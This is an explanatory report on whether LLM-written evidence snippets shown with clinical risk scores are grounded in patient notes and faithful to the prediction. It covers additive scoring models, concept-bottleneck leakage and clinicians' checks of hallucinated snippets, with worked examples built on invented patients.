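# LLM-Written Evidence for Clinical Risk Scores: Whether It Is True to the Notes and Faithful to the Prediction

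## How an LLM's written evidence comes to accompany a risk score

Some clinical prediction systems show clinicians a risk score with evidence snippets. The risk score is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient has, or will develop, a given condition or outcome. The snippets are short statements about the patient that a large language model (LLM) wrote from the patient's notes to support the score. A doctor might see "pneumonia risk 40%" and under it "temperature 38.9 °C overnight". A good score can appear with a false snippet, or a poor score with a true one. The effects a false snippet can have depend largely on how the system produced it.

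### Notes, and why nobody reads them all

An electronic health record (EHR) is the database in which a hospital or clinic keeps a patient's information. Part of it is structured, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory values and prescriptions. Much of the rest is free text, such as progress notes, nursing notes, discharge summaries and records of phone calls. A finding relevant to today's diagnosis may appear in a single line of a note written years ago.

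Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes already in patients' charts at 730,968 emergency visits in one US health system. In 2006 the median patient arrived with 5 notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. The count leaves out laboratory and radiology reports and everything from other hospitals, so the full record is larger. Individual notes have also grown. At another US centre, the median outpatient note went from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, according to *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*.

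The amount of text in patient records has grown, but clinicians' time to read it has not. An emergency physician who takes on three new patients an hour has about 20 minutes for each, to cover the interview, examination, tests, treatment and paperwork. Patterson and colleagues estimate that physicians have a few minutes at most to look through old notes. LLM-written snippets are meant to make up for this lack of reading time.

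Much of the research uses MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from patients treated in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. It includes both structured data and notes, which is rare in public medical data. Because the records are old and come from intensive care at a single hospital, results may not carry over to a clinic today.

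### Risk scores and AUROC

Researchers usually grade a risk score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

Suppose two patients who develop pneumonia have scores of 0.40 and 0.10, and three who stay well have 0.30, 0.08 and 0.05. Of the six pairs of one sick and one well patient, the sick patient has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Dividing every score by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a patient at 40% risk then appears to be at 4%.

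AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model with a good AUROC can still give bad probabilities. *EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) tested several LLMs on predicting death within a year of leaving hospital. Given the full record, Llama-3.1-70B had a good AUROC of 0.799 but an accuracy of only 0.419. About 41% of the patients in the dataset died, so predicting death for everyone would have been about as accurate.

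When an outcome is rare, a model can rank patients well and still raise many false alarms. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, report an AUROC of 0.855 for a model of death in intensive care, where 8.1% of patients died. The same model's AUPRC was 0.332. AUPRC is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over looser and stricter thresholds. A random ranking would score about 0.08, so the model does much better than chance, but many of the patients it flags survive. Neither AUROC nor AUPRC measures whether the sentences under the score are true.

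### Extractive and abstractive snippets

An extractive snippet copies words from a note. An abstractive snippet is new text that the model composes.

Copying sentences from a patient's notes is safer than having an LLM write the evidence. *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) compares LLMs with an older search method that returns the 20 sentences in the notes closest in meaning to a list of risk factors. This method is "incapable of hallucinating content" because it only copies what is in the record. It can still mislead, since a sentence from a six-year-old note may no longer be true.

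Designers mostly let the LLM write evidence in its own words, despite the greater risk of hallucination, because the evidence for a diagnosis is often spread across several sentences. In the study by Ahsan and colleagues, one snippet for a suspected brain bleed was "Recent fossa surgery and now on anticoagulants". Each fact matters alone, and together they make a bleed highly likely. An LLM can combine such facts in one snippet. It also needs no special training for each diagnosis, only a different question, and it can condense hundreds of notes into a few lines that a smaller model can process. *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Flynn and colleagues, 2024) uses abstractive snippets for this flexibility and names hallucination as the drawback. Radiologists in the Ahsan study found that 9.4% of one model's snippets had no support in the note.

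As a compromise, Li and colleagues have the LLM write its own reasoning but attach a word-for-word quotation to each point. Since an LLM may misquote even when told to copy, a separate program searches the cited note for the quoted words.

### Grounded, faithful and plausible

Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 68, in intensive care and short of breath. A system estimates her risk of pneumonia at 0.40 and shows four snippets of evidence. We can ask three separate questions about each snippet.

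A snippet is *grounded* if the source note supports it. It is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the score, which for Mrs Hale means, roughly, that the score would have been different without it. It is *plausible* if a clinician finds it a convincing reason.

| Snippet | Grounded? | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Temperature 38.9 °C overnight" | Yes, it is in a nursing note | Yes, the score is 0.27 without it | Yes |
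| "Wears hearing aids" | Yes, it is in the admission note | No, the score stays at 0.40 | No |
| "Transferred from Ward 7" | No, Ward 7 was full and she came from Ward 9 | Yes, the score is 0.31 without it | No |
| "Choked while drinking yesterday" | No, it is in no note | No, the score stays at 0.40 | Yes, inhaled fluid is a familiar cause |

A model trained on past patients could well have learned that Ward 7 sent many pneumonia cases, which would explain why the ward moved the score. The choking episode is the most worrying snippet because a busy doctor might act on it, even though it appears nowhere in the record and played no part in the score. An LLM in the study by Ahsan and colleagues made a similar error for a patient with suspected demyelination (loss of the insulation around nerve fibres). It gave "axonal degeneration" as evidence, a finding classically associated with the disease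 but absent from the patient's notes.

The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation can have either property without the other. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, as when a judge mistakes a convincing account of a reoffending prediction for the model's real reasoning.

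They also argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. People rate plausibility instead. In a clinical study, a doctor with the chart open can establish whether a snippet is grounded in the notes, and the doctor's opinion is the right measure of whether it is plausible. But doctors' approval does not show that the snippet moved the score. Showing that requires knowledge of how the model is built, or an experiment on it. Even then, the answer is usually a matter of degree and less clear-cut than a table of results suggests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

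A snippet can also be true without being grounded. Mrs Hale may have choked without anyone writing it down, but the snippet would still be a hallucination in the sense that matters here, because nothing in the source supports it. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summarisation errors, gives the example that if a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which garble what is in the source, such as the wrong ward, from extrinsic ones, which add something from outside it, such as the choking.

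The literature uses "faithful" for two of these three properties. In Maynez and colleagues' paper and much of the later work on summarisation, a faithful summary is one that its source supports, which is what "grounded" means here. Ahsan and colleagues use the word that way when they ask whether a summary "faithfully reflects an underlying patient record". A year later McInerney and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, used it in the other sense when they wrote of "faithful relationships" between pieces of evidence and a prediction.

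The confusion has consequences for how to read a result. Li and colleagues report "rationale faithfulness" as the share of explanations that pass 22 checks. The checks cover whether the quotations exist and whether the reasoning follows from them. Not one tests whether the quoted finding moved the score, so a high pass rate is evidence of grounding and coherence. (Their system does estimate influence on the score, by a separate calculation.)

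Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, criticize the same inconsistency in work on LLMs that cite documents. They propose a stricter definition, under which a faithful citation must both support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. The Ward 7 snippet could not be faithful under that definition, because it is false. This report treats the two conditions separately, because a false snippet that changes a score is one of the main things to look for.

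### Three orders of work

Some systems produce the evidence before the score, so a false snippet can change the score itself. When the score comes first, a false snippet can only affect how the reader understands it.

McInerney and colleagues extract the evidence before computing the risk. For each note, they ask an LLM whether the patient has, or is at risk of, a condition. If it answers yes, they use another prompt to ask for the evidence. A second model, called a neural additive model, then computes the risk from these snippets of evidence alone by scoring each one separately and averaging the results.

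An error at either prompt can produce a false snippet. If the LLM wrongly answers yes to the first, the second leads it to justify that mistake. Ahsan and colleagues, who devised the two-step routine, compared it with a single combined prompt on 40 notes from patients without the condition in question. With the combined prompt, their two LLMs correctly answered no for only 7.5% and 27.9% of the notes. With separate prompts, both answered no every time. The routine helps a lot with false alarms, but it does not check what the LLM writes after a yes.

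In this design, a false snippet can change the score. The second model never receives the notes, so it treats an invented choking episode the same as a real one and cannot use a finding that the LLM overlooked.

The evidence an LLM writes can contain opinions as well as errors. One snippet in the study by McInerney and colleagues describes an irregular heartbeat and ends "The patient is at risk of pulmonary edema", and the risk model receives that judgement as input along with the finding. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) describes LLM-written summaries of the record that are used as input for a trained predictor and include a section weighing up the evidence. The paper also describes a version of the summaries that removes words such as "suggests" and any assessment of risk, so that the LLM's judgement isn't presented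 as a fact about the patient.

Some systems compute the risk score first and then have an LLM explain it. Zhu and colleagues computed the risk of death from vital signs, laboratory values and similar data with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. They then gave an LLM the patient's data and the probability and asked for an explanation. The LLM was not told which values had affected the probability, so it could only pick out findings that usually go with a high risk. Li and colleagues gave their LLM more information. Their predictor selected passages from the record and computed the score, and a further calculation measured how much each passage contributed. The LLM received the passages in order of contribution and wrote the reasons.

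Here the LLM writes the evidence after the score is computed, so a false statement cannot change the score, but it can mislead the reader. The LLM can invent a finding, or credit a real one with an influence on the score that it never had. In the design of Li and colleagues, an irrelevant passage can still affect the score if the predictor has learned to rely on it, but the passage at least comes from the record.

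Some systems use an LLM both before and after the risk score is computed. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes one for suspected appendicitis in children. An LLM turns the clinician's narrative into a table of values, XGBoost computes the risk from the table, and the LLM writes the report. Of the LLM's errors, only those in the table can change the score. A filter removes impossible values before scoring, but a wrong value within the normal range would presumably get through.

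The simplest design is to give one LLM the record and ask for its reasoning and its prediction in a single response. False or irrelevant statements can appear anywhere in the text, and it is hard to tell whether they change the score. An LLM generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. If the reasons come first, an invented choking episode, for example, is already part of the input when the model generates the score, and may raise it. Reasons written after the score cannot have affected it.

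*TRIAGE* (2026) sampled ten responses from one LLM on the same patient, with instructions to give the reasoning before the prediction. One response cited only signs of deterioration and predicted death. Another cited only signs of stabilisation and predicted survival. Every finding in both could have been grounded in the notes, and a clinician who read only one of them might well have agreed with it. The text does not show whether the chosen findings led to the prediction or an early lean towards one outcome led to the choice of findings.

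*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that an LLM explaining itself has no access to information about how it made the prediction, so its account is unlikely to be genuine introspection. The paper also grants that asking for an explanation can alter the decision. Both points seem right, which would mean that written reasons can influence a score without accurately describing how the LLM produced it.

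The best clinical numbers on this so far come from exam questions, not patient notes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six LLMs answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. This figure probably understates how many of the cited concepts the models used, because a diagnosis supported by three good reasons will usually stay the same if one is removed.

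## What an additive model guarantees about its evidence, and what it does not

Bolla and colleagues had to delete a concept from the question and ask again to find out whether an LLM had used it. McInerney and colleagues built a risk model that makes this kind of experiment unnecessary. It scores each snippet separately and averages the results, so anyone with the scores can calculate exactly how much each snippet affected the prediction. Few systems guarantee this kind of faithfulness. However, the guarantee applies only after the LLM has written the snippets, and even then it has some odd consequences.

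### From notes to snippets

The system predicts diagnoses of pneumonia, pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) and cancer in intensive care patients. A clinician on the team listed risk factors for each diagnosis, such as trouble swallowing for pneumonia, a recent heart attack for pulmonary edema and night sweats for cancer. Each diagnosis and risk factor is a query, and the LLM FLAN-T5-XXL answers questions about each query for each note.

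For a diagnosis such as pneumonia, the LLM goes through two rounds of a yes/no question followed by a request for evidence. The first round covers whether the patient is at risk of pneumonia and why, and the second covers whether the patient has it and what the signs are. For a risk factor such as a fever, there is only one round. Each "yes" produces at most one snippet, however many relevant findings the note contains.

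All the snippets then go into one pool, and the model uses the whole pool for each of the three diagnoses. A snippet the LLM wrote in answer to a question about smoking can therefore raise or lower the predicted risk of pneumonia.

### From snippets to a risk

ClinicalBERT, a smaller language model trained on hospital notes, turns each snippet separately into a list of numbers. The system multiplies each number by its own weight, learned for the diagnosis, and adds up the products. The total is the snippet's log-odds term for that diagnosis.

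The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, in this case about −2.2. Adding 0.7 to the log odds roughly doubles the odds, and subtracting 0.7 roughly halves them. A function written σ converts log odds back into a probability. With $E$ snippets, the risk of diagnosis $i$ is

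$$p_i = \sigma\left(b_i + \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E} s_{ij}\right), \qquad s_{ij} = w_i \cdot f(e_j)$$

Here $e_j$ is a snippet, $f(e_j)$ is the list of numbers ClinicalBERT produces for it, $w_i$ is the list for the diagnosis, $s_{ij}$ is the log-odds term, and $b_i$ is the starting point before any evidence.

Most models learn this starting point from the data. McInerney and colleagues instead set it to the log odds of the diagnosis's prevalence in the training sample. If the evidence averages out to zero, the model predicts that prevalence. A hospital where the disease is rarer could lower $b_i$ and keep the rest of the model, if the same findings carry the same weight there.

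Because the terms do not interact, the model can also compute a risk from one snippet alone. This is the snippet vote:

$$v_{ij} = \sigma(b_i + s_{ij})$$

The system also uses the log-odds terms to decide which snippets a clinician sees first. It ranks each snippet by the average of its squared terms over the $Q$ diagnoses, here three:

$$r_j = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} s_{ij}^2$$

Squaring gives evidence against a diagnosis the same weight as evidence for it, and it favours snippets that matter a lot for one diagnosis. A snippet with a term of 2.0 for cancer and zero for the other two diagnoses gets a rank score of 1.33. A snippet with 0.7 for all three gets only 0.49, although its terms have a slightly higher sum. As a result, a clinician worried about pneumonia may first have to read strong evidence about cancer.

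### A worked example

Suppose 10% of the patients in the training sample had pneumonia, and the LLM wrote four snippets about an invented patient, Mr Dunn. The snippets' log-odds terms average 0.5. Adding this to −2.2, the log-odds of 10%, gives −1.7, or a risk of about 15.5%.

| Snippet | Log-odds term | Snippet vote | Mr Dunn's risk without the snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Choked while drinking yesterday" | +2.0 | 45% | 10.0% |
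| "Lives in a nursing home" | +0.2 | 12% | 16.8% |
| "Walks without help" | −0.2 | 8% | 18.8% |
| "Wears hearing aids" | 0 | 10% | 17.8% |

Now suppose Mr Dunn never choked and no note mentions it. The display is still faithful, because the choking snippet raised his risk from 10% to 15.5% and the system correctly puts it at the top of the list. A clinician who trusts the display learns why the model gave that score, but the reason is a false claim about Mr Dunn. Because the model is additive, anyone who finds the error can delete the snippet and get the corrected risk immediately, without guessing how the rest of the score would change.

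The last column of the table shows that removing the nursing home snippet *raises* Mr Dunn's risk, from 15.5% to 16.8%, even though its vote of 12% is above the starting risk of 10% and so looks like evidence for pneumonia. The hearing aids snippet has a term of zero, yet it lowers his risk by more than two percentage points. This happens because the model averages the snippets' terms. Any snippet with a term below the average of the others lowers the result, even if its own vote is above the starting risk.

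Neural additive models normally add the terms up, which avoids this problem. McInerney and colleagues averaged them instead because the number of snippets varies greatly between patients and averaging worked better. With averaging, a snippet's vote differs from its effect on the score, so a display that shows only the vote can mislead readers about the effect. If Mr Dunn had 20 snippets and all but the choking one had a term of zero, the choking snippet would still show a vote of 45%, but it would raise his risk only from 10% to 10.9%.

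Averaging also gives extra weight to repeated evidence. Clinicians often copy text from one note into the next, and the annotators in the study found 21 near-duplicate snippets. If the LLM had written the choking snippet from two notes instead of one, Mr Dunn's predicted risk would be 19.8%.

The votes may be too extreme. McInerney and colleagues noticed that the votes' size seemed "artificially inflated", and told the clinicians in their study to judge mainly whether each vote pointed in the right direction. They suggest that strong snippets may have to compensate for all the snippets that contribute nothing. This is plausible, because one informative snippet among 20 would need a log-odds term of 10 to raise the average by 0.5. At a prevalence of 10%, its vote would then be above 99.9%. Another possibility they raise is that the votes look extreme because the ranking shows readers the most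 extreme snippets.

### Where the guarantee stops

The formula shows exactly how the snippets produce the score, but not how the LLM determines from the note whether a finding exists and how to word it. That earlier step is as opaque as any other use of an LLM, and inspecting the votes will not reveal a finding that the LLM overlooked. A clinician who later compared the LLM's reworded snippets with their source notes found that five were wholly or partly hallucinated.

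In McInerney and colleagues' model, the scorer also receives the query that produced the snippet and the age of the note in days. If the query was "pneumonia", a snippet about a cough recorded five days ago has "pneumonia" before it and "day -5" after it. The vote is based on all of this text, so the same sentence about a cough could get a different vote if it came from a query about wheezing.

The query term may affect a snippet's vote more than it appears to. A snippet is labeled "pneumonia" only if the LLM has already answered yes to a question about pneumonia, so the label passes that answer to the scorer. If the snippet describes a cough, part of its vote may come from the LLM's answer rather than from the cough. None of the published comparisons separates the two effects.

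Clinicians also saw only part of the evidence. In the study, annotators looked at the top-ranked snippets and could ask for more, up to ten. McInerney and colleagues separately tested limits on how many snippets the model could use, and its performance suffered only when the limit fell below 20. For a patient with a long record, then, snippets that nobody looked at can contribute to the score, and some of these may be false even if the top ten are all true. A display could easily show how much of the total evidence comes from snippets further down the list, since the model already computes the numbers needed.

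An additive model also cannot learn that findings in separate snippets mean more together than apart. If the LLM puts recent surgery and anticoagulants in one snippet, as in the brain-bleed example from Ahsan and colleagues, ClinicalBERT can respond to the combination. If it puts them in separate snippets, the model can only average two weaker terms. The predicted risk can therefore change with how the LLM divides up its sentences. A snippet's vote also doesn't show which words produced it, so when a snippet is half true, readers can't tell whether the vote came from the true half or the false half.

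### Labels from the same LLM

To train the scorer, McInerney and colleagues needed to know which patients eventually received each diagnosis, and when. Hospital diagnosis codes are often inaccurate and appear only at the end of a stay, so the researchers used FLAN-T5-XXL again to extract diagnoses from later notes. They prompted the model to determine whether a note contained a confident diagnosis, then to identify the diagnosis, and then to turn its answer into a list of terms. A program then matched the terms to the three diagnoses.

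Clinicians checked the notes from which the LLM had extracted a diagnosis and agreed with about 80% or more of the labels for each condition. They also agreed well with one another about which labels were correct (kappa 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This check measures only precision, so it does not show how many diagnoses the LLM missed.

The bigger worry is that the same LLM wrote both the evidence and the labels, so the same errors could appear in both. With an early version of the label prompts, the LLM sometimes recorded pneumonia when the note had ruled it out, though McInerney and colleagues noticed this and changed the prompt. If the LLM tended to make this mistake both when writing evidence from earlier notes and when writing labels from later ones, the scorer would learn that the false snippet predicts the false label. This would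 raise the AUROC, because the test uses labels from the same LLM. The precision check limits the problem, since at most about a fifth of the positive labels can be wrong, but a test against diagnoses from an independent source would be much more convincing.

### What the design costs in accuracy

McInerney and colleagues compared their additive model with ClinicalBERT, used directly as a predictor, and Clinical Longformer, which accepts longer texts. Both are ordinary language models whose predictions cannot be broken down in this way. The last column gives recall, the share of true cases that a model flagged.

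| Model | Input | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | LLM-written snippets | 0.733 | 15.0% |
| ClinicalBERT | LLM-written snippets | 0.740 | 22.7% |
| Additive model | Sentences copied from the notes | 0.795 | 20.5% |
| Clinical Longformer | Text of the notes | 0.796 | 28.8% |
| ClinicalBERT | Text of the notes | 0.756 | 16.8% |

Making the model additive barely lowers its AUROC. The additive model matches Longformer on copied sentences and is only 0.007 behind ClinicalBERT on LLM-written snippets. It flags fewer true cases than either. A lower threshold would raise its recall but also cause more false alarms.

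Most of the loss comes from replacing copied sentences with LLM-written snippets, which lowers the additive model's AUROC from 0.795 to 0.733. The LLM presumably leaves out information that the scorer could have used.

The copied-sentence version therefore looks very attractive. It is just as faithful to the prediction, it predicts better, and its evidence is copied directly from the notes. The argument for LLM-written snippets is readability, since the clinicians in the study rated them useful more often than copied sentences. That is a reasonable benefit to want, but it comes with a less accurate score and a risk of invented evidence.

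### Fixed questions and the problem of leakage

Free-text snippets are hard to check systematically because they can contain anything. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) instead fixed the questions in advance. An expert wrote yes/no questions, such as whether the patient has an enlarged heart, and FLAN-T5-XXL answered them for each patient. A logistic regression then predicted the outcome from a weighted sum of the answers. A clinician can check each answer against the notes, and each question has the same weight for every patient.

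The regression did not use plain yes/no answers, however. It used the probability that the LLM gave to "yes", as a share of the probability it gave to "yes" and "no" together:

$$\text{feature} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Replacing these probabilities with yes-or-no answers lowered the AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the task. The *CHiLL* paper attributes the drop to losing the LLM's uncertainty, which is useful when a note is ambiguous. But a clinician has no way to check a probability such as "enlarged heart: 0.63", whereas they can check "enlarged heart: yes" against an X-ray report.

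A readable model's weights can accurately reflect its inputs even when those inputs don't measure what their labels describe. *CHiLL* fitted two regressions to predict readmission to hospital, one on real diagnosis codes and the other on the LLM's answers to questions about the same codes. Coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries) was among the strongest predictors only in the LLM version. McInerney and colleagues suspect that the LLM was answering the question badly. The large weight correctly shows that the regression relied on those answers, but not that narrowed arteries predict readmission.

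They also warn against questions that restate the outcome. The answer to "Is the patient at risk of death?" will help to predict death, but a clinician who sees a yes learns nothing about why the patient is at risk, because the judgement was made in the LLM instead of the regression.

Machine-learning researchers have studied this kind of problem in concept bottleneck models. These models first estimate human-understandable concepts, such as "bone spurs" on an X-ray, and then predict the outcome only from those concepts. This design is meant to let a person follow the reasoning, but the estimated value of a concept often carries information beyond the concept itself, which is called leakage.

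Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) give an example from bird photographs in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*. A person who sees no grey breast on a bird answers 0 when asked whether it has one. A model that outputs a number between 0 and 1 may give 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a grey head. The second part of the model can learn to use that 0.2 as a hint about the species, but a person would read it as a 20% chance of a grey breast. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also concludes, for such values in general, that leakage prevents people from reading them as the probability that the concept is present.

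Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores for measuring the problem. Interconcept leakage is extra information that one concept's value carries about other concepts. Concepts-task leakage is extra information about the outcome:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the outcome. $I(\hat{c}_i; y)$ is how much knowing the model's value for the concept reduces that uncertainty, and $I(c_i; y)$ is how much knowing the concept's true value reduces it. If knowing whether a patient truly has pneumonia removes 10% of the uncertainty about death, and knowing the model's value for "pneumonia" removes 25%, the score is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The model's value must then contain information about death beyond whether the patient has pneumonia.

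Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that leakage is sometimes needed because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model without leakage will fail to tell reptiles from other animals if "scales" is not on its list. He proposes allowing leakage as long as the model still responds properly when a person corrects the concepts, and he shows that suitable training can achieve this.

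This is a good argument about accuracy, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know what produced a particular score. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from the concept values alone, and replies that an incomplete concept list causes the same problem even without leakage. But if a model uses only the listed concepts, the reader can at least see everything it used, even if it predicts worse.

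LLM-written snippets leave more room for leakage than numbers do, since a sentence's wording can convey the LLM's overall impression of the patient. Feng and colleagues note that leakage is particularly severe when the same training process shapes both the concepts and the final prediction. McInerney and colleagues never trained the LLM in their 2024 system on the outcome, so it could not have learned to hide hints for the scorer. The LLM can still include its opinion, as it did in the snippet that ended by calling the patient at risk of pulmonary edema.

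### Letting the data choose the questions

Experts may not think of the right questions, so in Feng and colleagues' method, BC-LLM, an LLM suggests questions and a statistical test decides which to keep. The model has a few questions, often four to six. At each step, the method drops one and finds which phrases in the notes best predict the outcome given the remaining questions. The LLM uses these phrases to propose replacements and answers each proposed question for every patient.

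The safeguard lies in how the method splits the data. The LLM's proposals draw on one half of the patients, and the method tests them on the other half. In the simplest version, it replaces the old question $c$ with the new question $c'$ with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p(\text{held-out outcomes} \mid c',\ \text{other questions})}{p(\text{held-out outcomes} \mid c,\ \text{other questions})}\right)$$

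where both probabilities also depend on what the model learned from the first half. A question that predicts better always gets in, and a worse one gets in only occasionally. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method settles on the best-predicting questions as the data grow, even if the LLM's suggestions are poor.

One test of BC-LLM used real hospital notes with simulated outcomes, which depended on five known questions about alcohol, smoking, drug use, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the correct questions. On a real task, predicting readmission of heart failure patients, adding four of its questions about the notes to a hospital's existing model raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.64. The test set had only 500 patients and the 95% interval for the new figure runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement is uncertain.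 Four clinicians rated the relevance of BC-LLM's questions at 2.5 out of 3 on average, and those of the other methods at 2.1 or less.

The proof is about which questions the model ends up with, not whether the LLM answered them correctly for a given patient. A question the LLM answers badly for most patients will predict poorly and probably drop out, but one it answers correctly 95% of the time will stay, and a false answer will contribute to the score of one patient in 20.

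Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*. They built a model to identify acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, in the past records of 1,953 patients. The model combines 14 concepts from structured data, such as scores for organ failure, with eight yes/no answers that the LLM Llama-3 gave from the notes. For one patient with ARDS, the LLM wrongly reported a cardiac arrest, and the model changed its correct diagnosis to "no ARDS". When the researchers corrected that one answer, the model diagnosed ARDS again. As with Mr Dunn, the design made the error easy to fix once somebody had found it.

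Adding the LLM's answers improved performance by 8–10% over the same kinds of model without them. Narain and colleagues also argue that the notes reduce leakage because they were written independently of the labelling, but this is hard to accept. An expert assigned the ARDS labels by reading the patients' free-text notes, radiology reports and heart scans, and the LLM answered its questions from the same kinds of document. One of the eight questions was whether the text gave an overall impression of ARDS. That is close to asking for the label, which the *CHiLL* paper warned against.

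Using the two scores from Parisini and colleagues, they measured leakage only for the 14 structured concepts. They found lower interconcept leakage with the LLM's answers included and about the same concepts-task leakage. The scores require the true value of each concept, and nobody had established the true values for the LLM's eight, so they did not measure leakage through the LLM's answers, which is the main concern here.

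### Scoring the record itself

All of these designs place LLM-written text between the record and the score. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) removes it. Its model, CALM, divides an admission note into its existing sections, such as present illness, medical history and physical examination. An LLM scores each section separately without writing anything, and the model averages the scores and adds a starting value, much as in the formula for Mr Dunn. Since the evidence is the text of the note, the LLM cannot invent a finding. Every admission note also has the same eight sections, so a section's weight does not depend on how many snippets a patient has.

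CALM loses little accuracy by being additive. With the LLM Qwen3-8B, its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.862, against 0.874 for the same LLM reading the whole note. The gap in AUPRC was larger, 0.496 against 0.532, but K and colleagues narrowed it with two variants. One adds terms for pairs of sections, so that a laboratory value can count differently in an older patient, and reached 0.504. The other trains the additive model to imitate the LLM that reads the whole note, and reached 0.517. These results support the finding that additivity itself reduces accuracy only slightly. They do not show that CALM predicts better than the model in the 2024 study, because the tasks are different and the LLMs are newer.

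However, a section is much coarser evidence than a snippet. A clinician who learns that the present illness section raised the predicted risk still has to read it to find out why, which brings back some of the reading that snippets were supposed to save. Some results are also puzzling. The additive structure shows that the allergies section was among the most influential of the eight for predicting death, but it does not explain why.

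K and colleagues also tried a version with finer pieces, in which an LLM first turns the note into 50 questions and answers. This makes the contributions much easier to read, but the LLM can again introduce errors. The scorer also gave different risks to the answers "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", though both mean that the patient is breathing without extra oxygen. The ClinicalBERT scorer of the 2024 system can presumably also be sensitive to wording, in which case two equally true snippets about the same finding could have different votes.

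If a model is not additive, influence on its score has to be estimated instead of read directly from the model. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, do this for a model that predicts death within 30 days of leaving hospital. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns, and estimate how much each pattern moved the score. To check the estimates, they actually removed the patterns in 30 documents and ranked them by the effect. This ranking agreed very closely with the estimated one, with an average correlation of 0.976.

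So a good estimate can come close to what an additive model provides by design, at least on a small sample. But the patterns have no names, so an LLM reads the passages where a pattern is most active and describes the clinical concept it seems to represent. The estimate of a pattern's influence can be almost exactly right even when the description that a clinician reads is wrong.

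## What clinicians found when they checked snippets against the notes

To check whether a snippet is grounded, an expert has to look for the finding in the note. This takes time, so the studies that did it for snippets are small. The two main ones cover a few hundred snippets, all written by LLMs released in 2022 and 2023. Reviews from 2025 and 2026 are mostly larger, but they cover clinical summaries, so their error rates have to be adjusted before they can be applied to a risk display.

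### Three radiologists and sixteen cases

Ahsan and colleagues assembled 16 cases, each pairing a patient with one diagnosis from a brain scan report, such as stroke or sinusitis. Half the cases came from MIMIC-III and half from emergency patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The LLM FLAN-T5-XXL wrote 184 snippets from the patients' notes, and the smaller Mistral-Instruct wrote 135. Three radiologists with 8 to 25 years of experience assessed the snippets. For each one, a radiologist first checked whether the source note supported it. The software highlighted sentences that closely resembled the snippet, and if those didn't support it, the radiologist read the whole note. If the radiologist found support, they rated how useful the snippet was for the diagnosis.

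On average, 9.4% of FLAN-T5's snippets and 4.9% of Mistral-Instruct's had no support in the note. The radiologists still found the LLMs' evidence useful more often than the sentences the older search method copied. For the Boston patients, they rated 59.0% of Mistral-Instruct's evidence useful, 48.4% of FLAN-T5's and 39.7% of the copied sentences.

Some of the invented evidence would have been very relevant to a radiologist if it were true. In one case, Mistral-Instruct wrote that the patient had a history of chemoradiation necrosis, the death of tissue after combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy. The record contained no such history, and the LLM had restated the suspected diagnosis as a past event. In another case, an LLM wrote that the patient was taking many medications that can cause small vessel disease, without naming any. A radiologist went through the note and found no such medications.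 Vague claims like this are slow to check because there is no particular word to search for.

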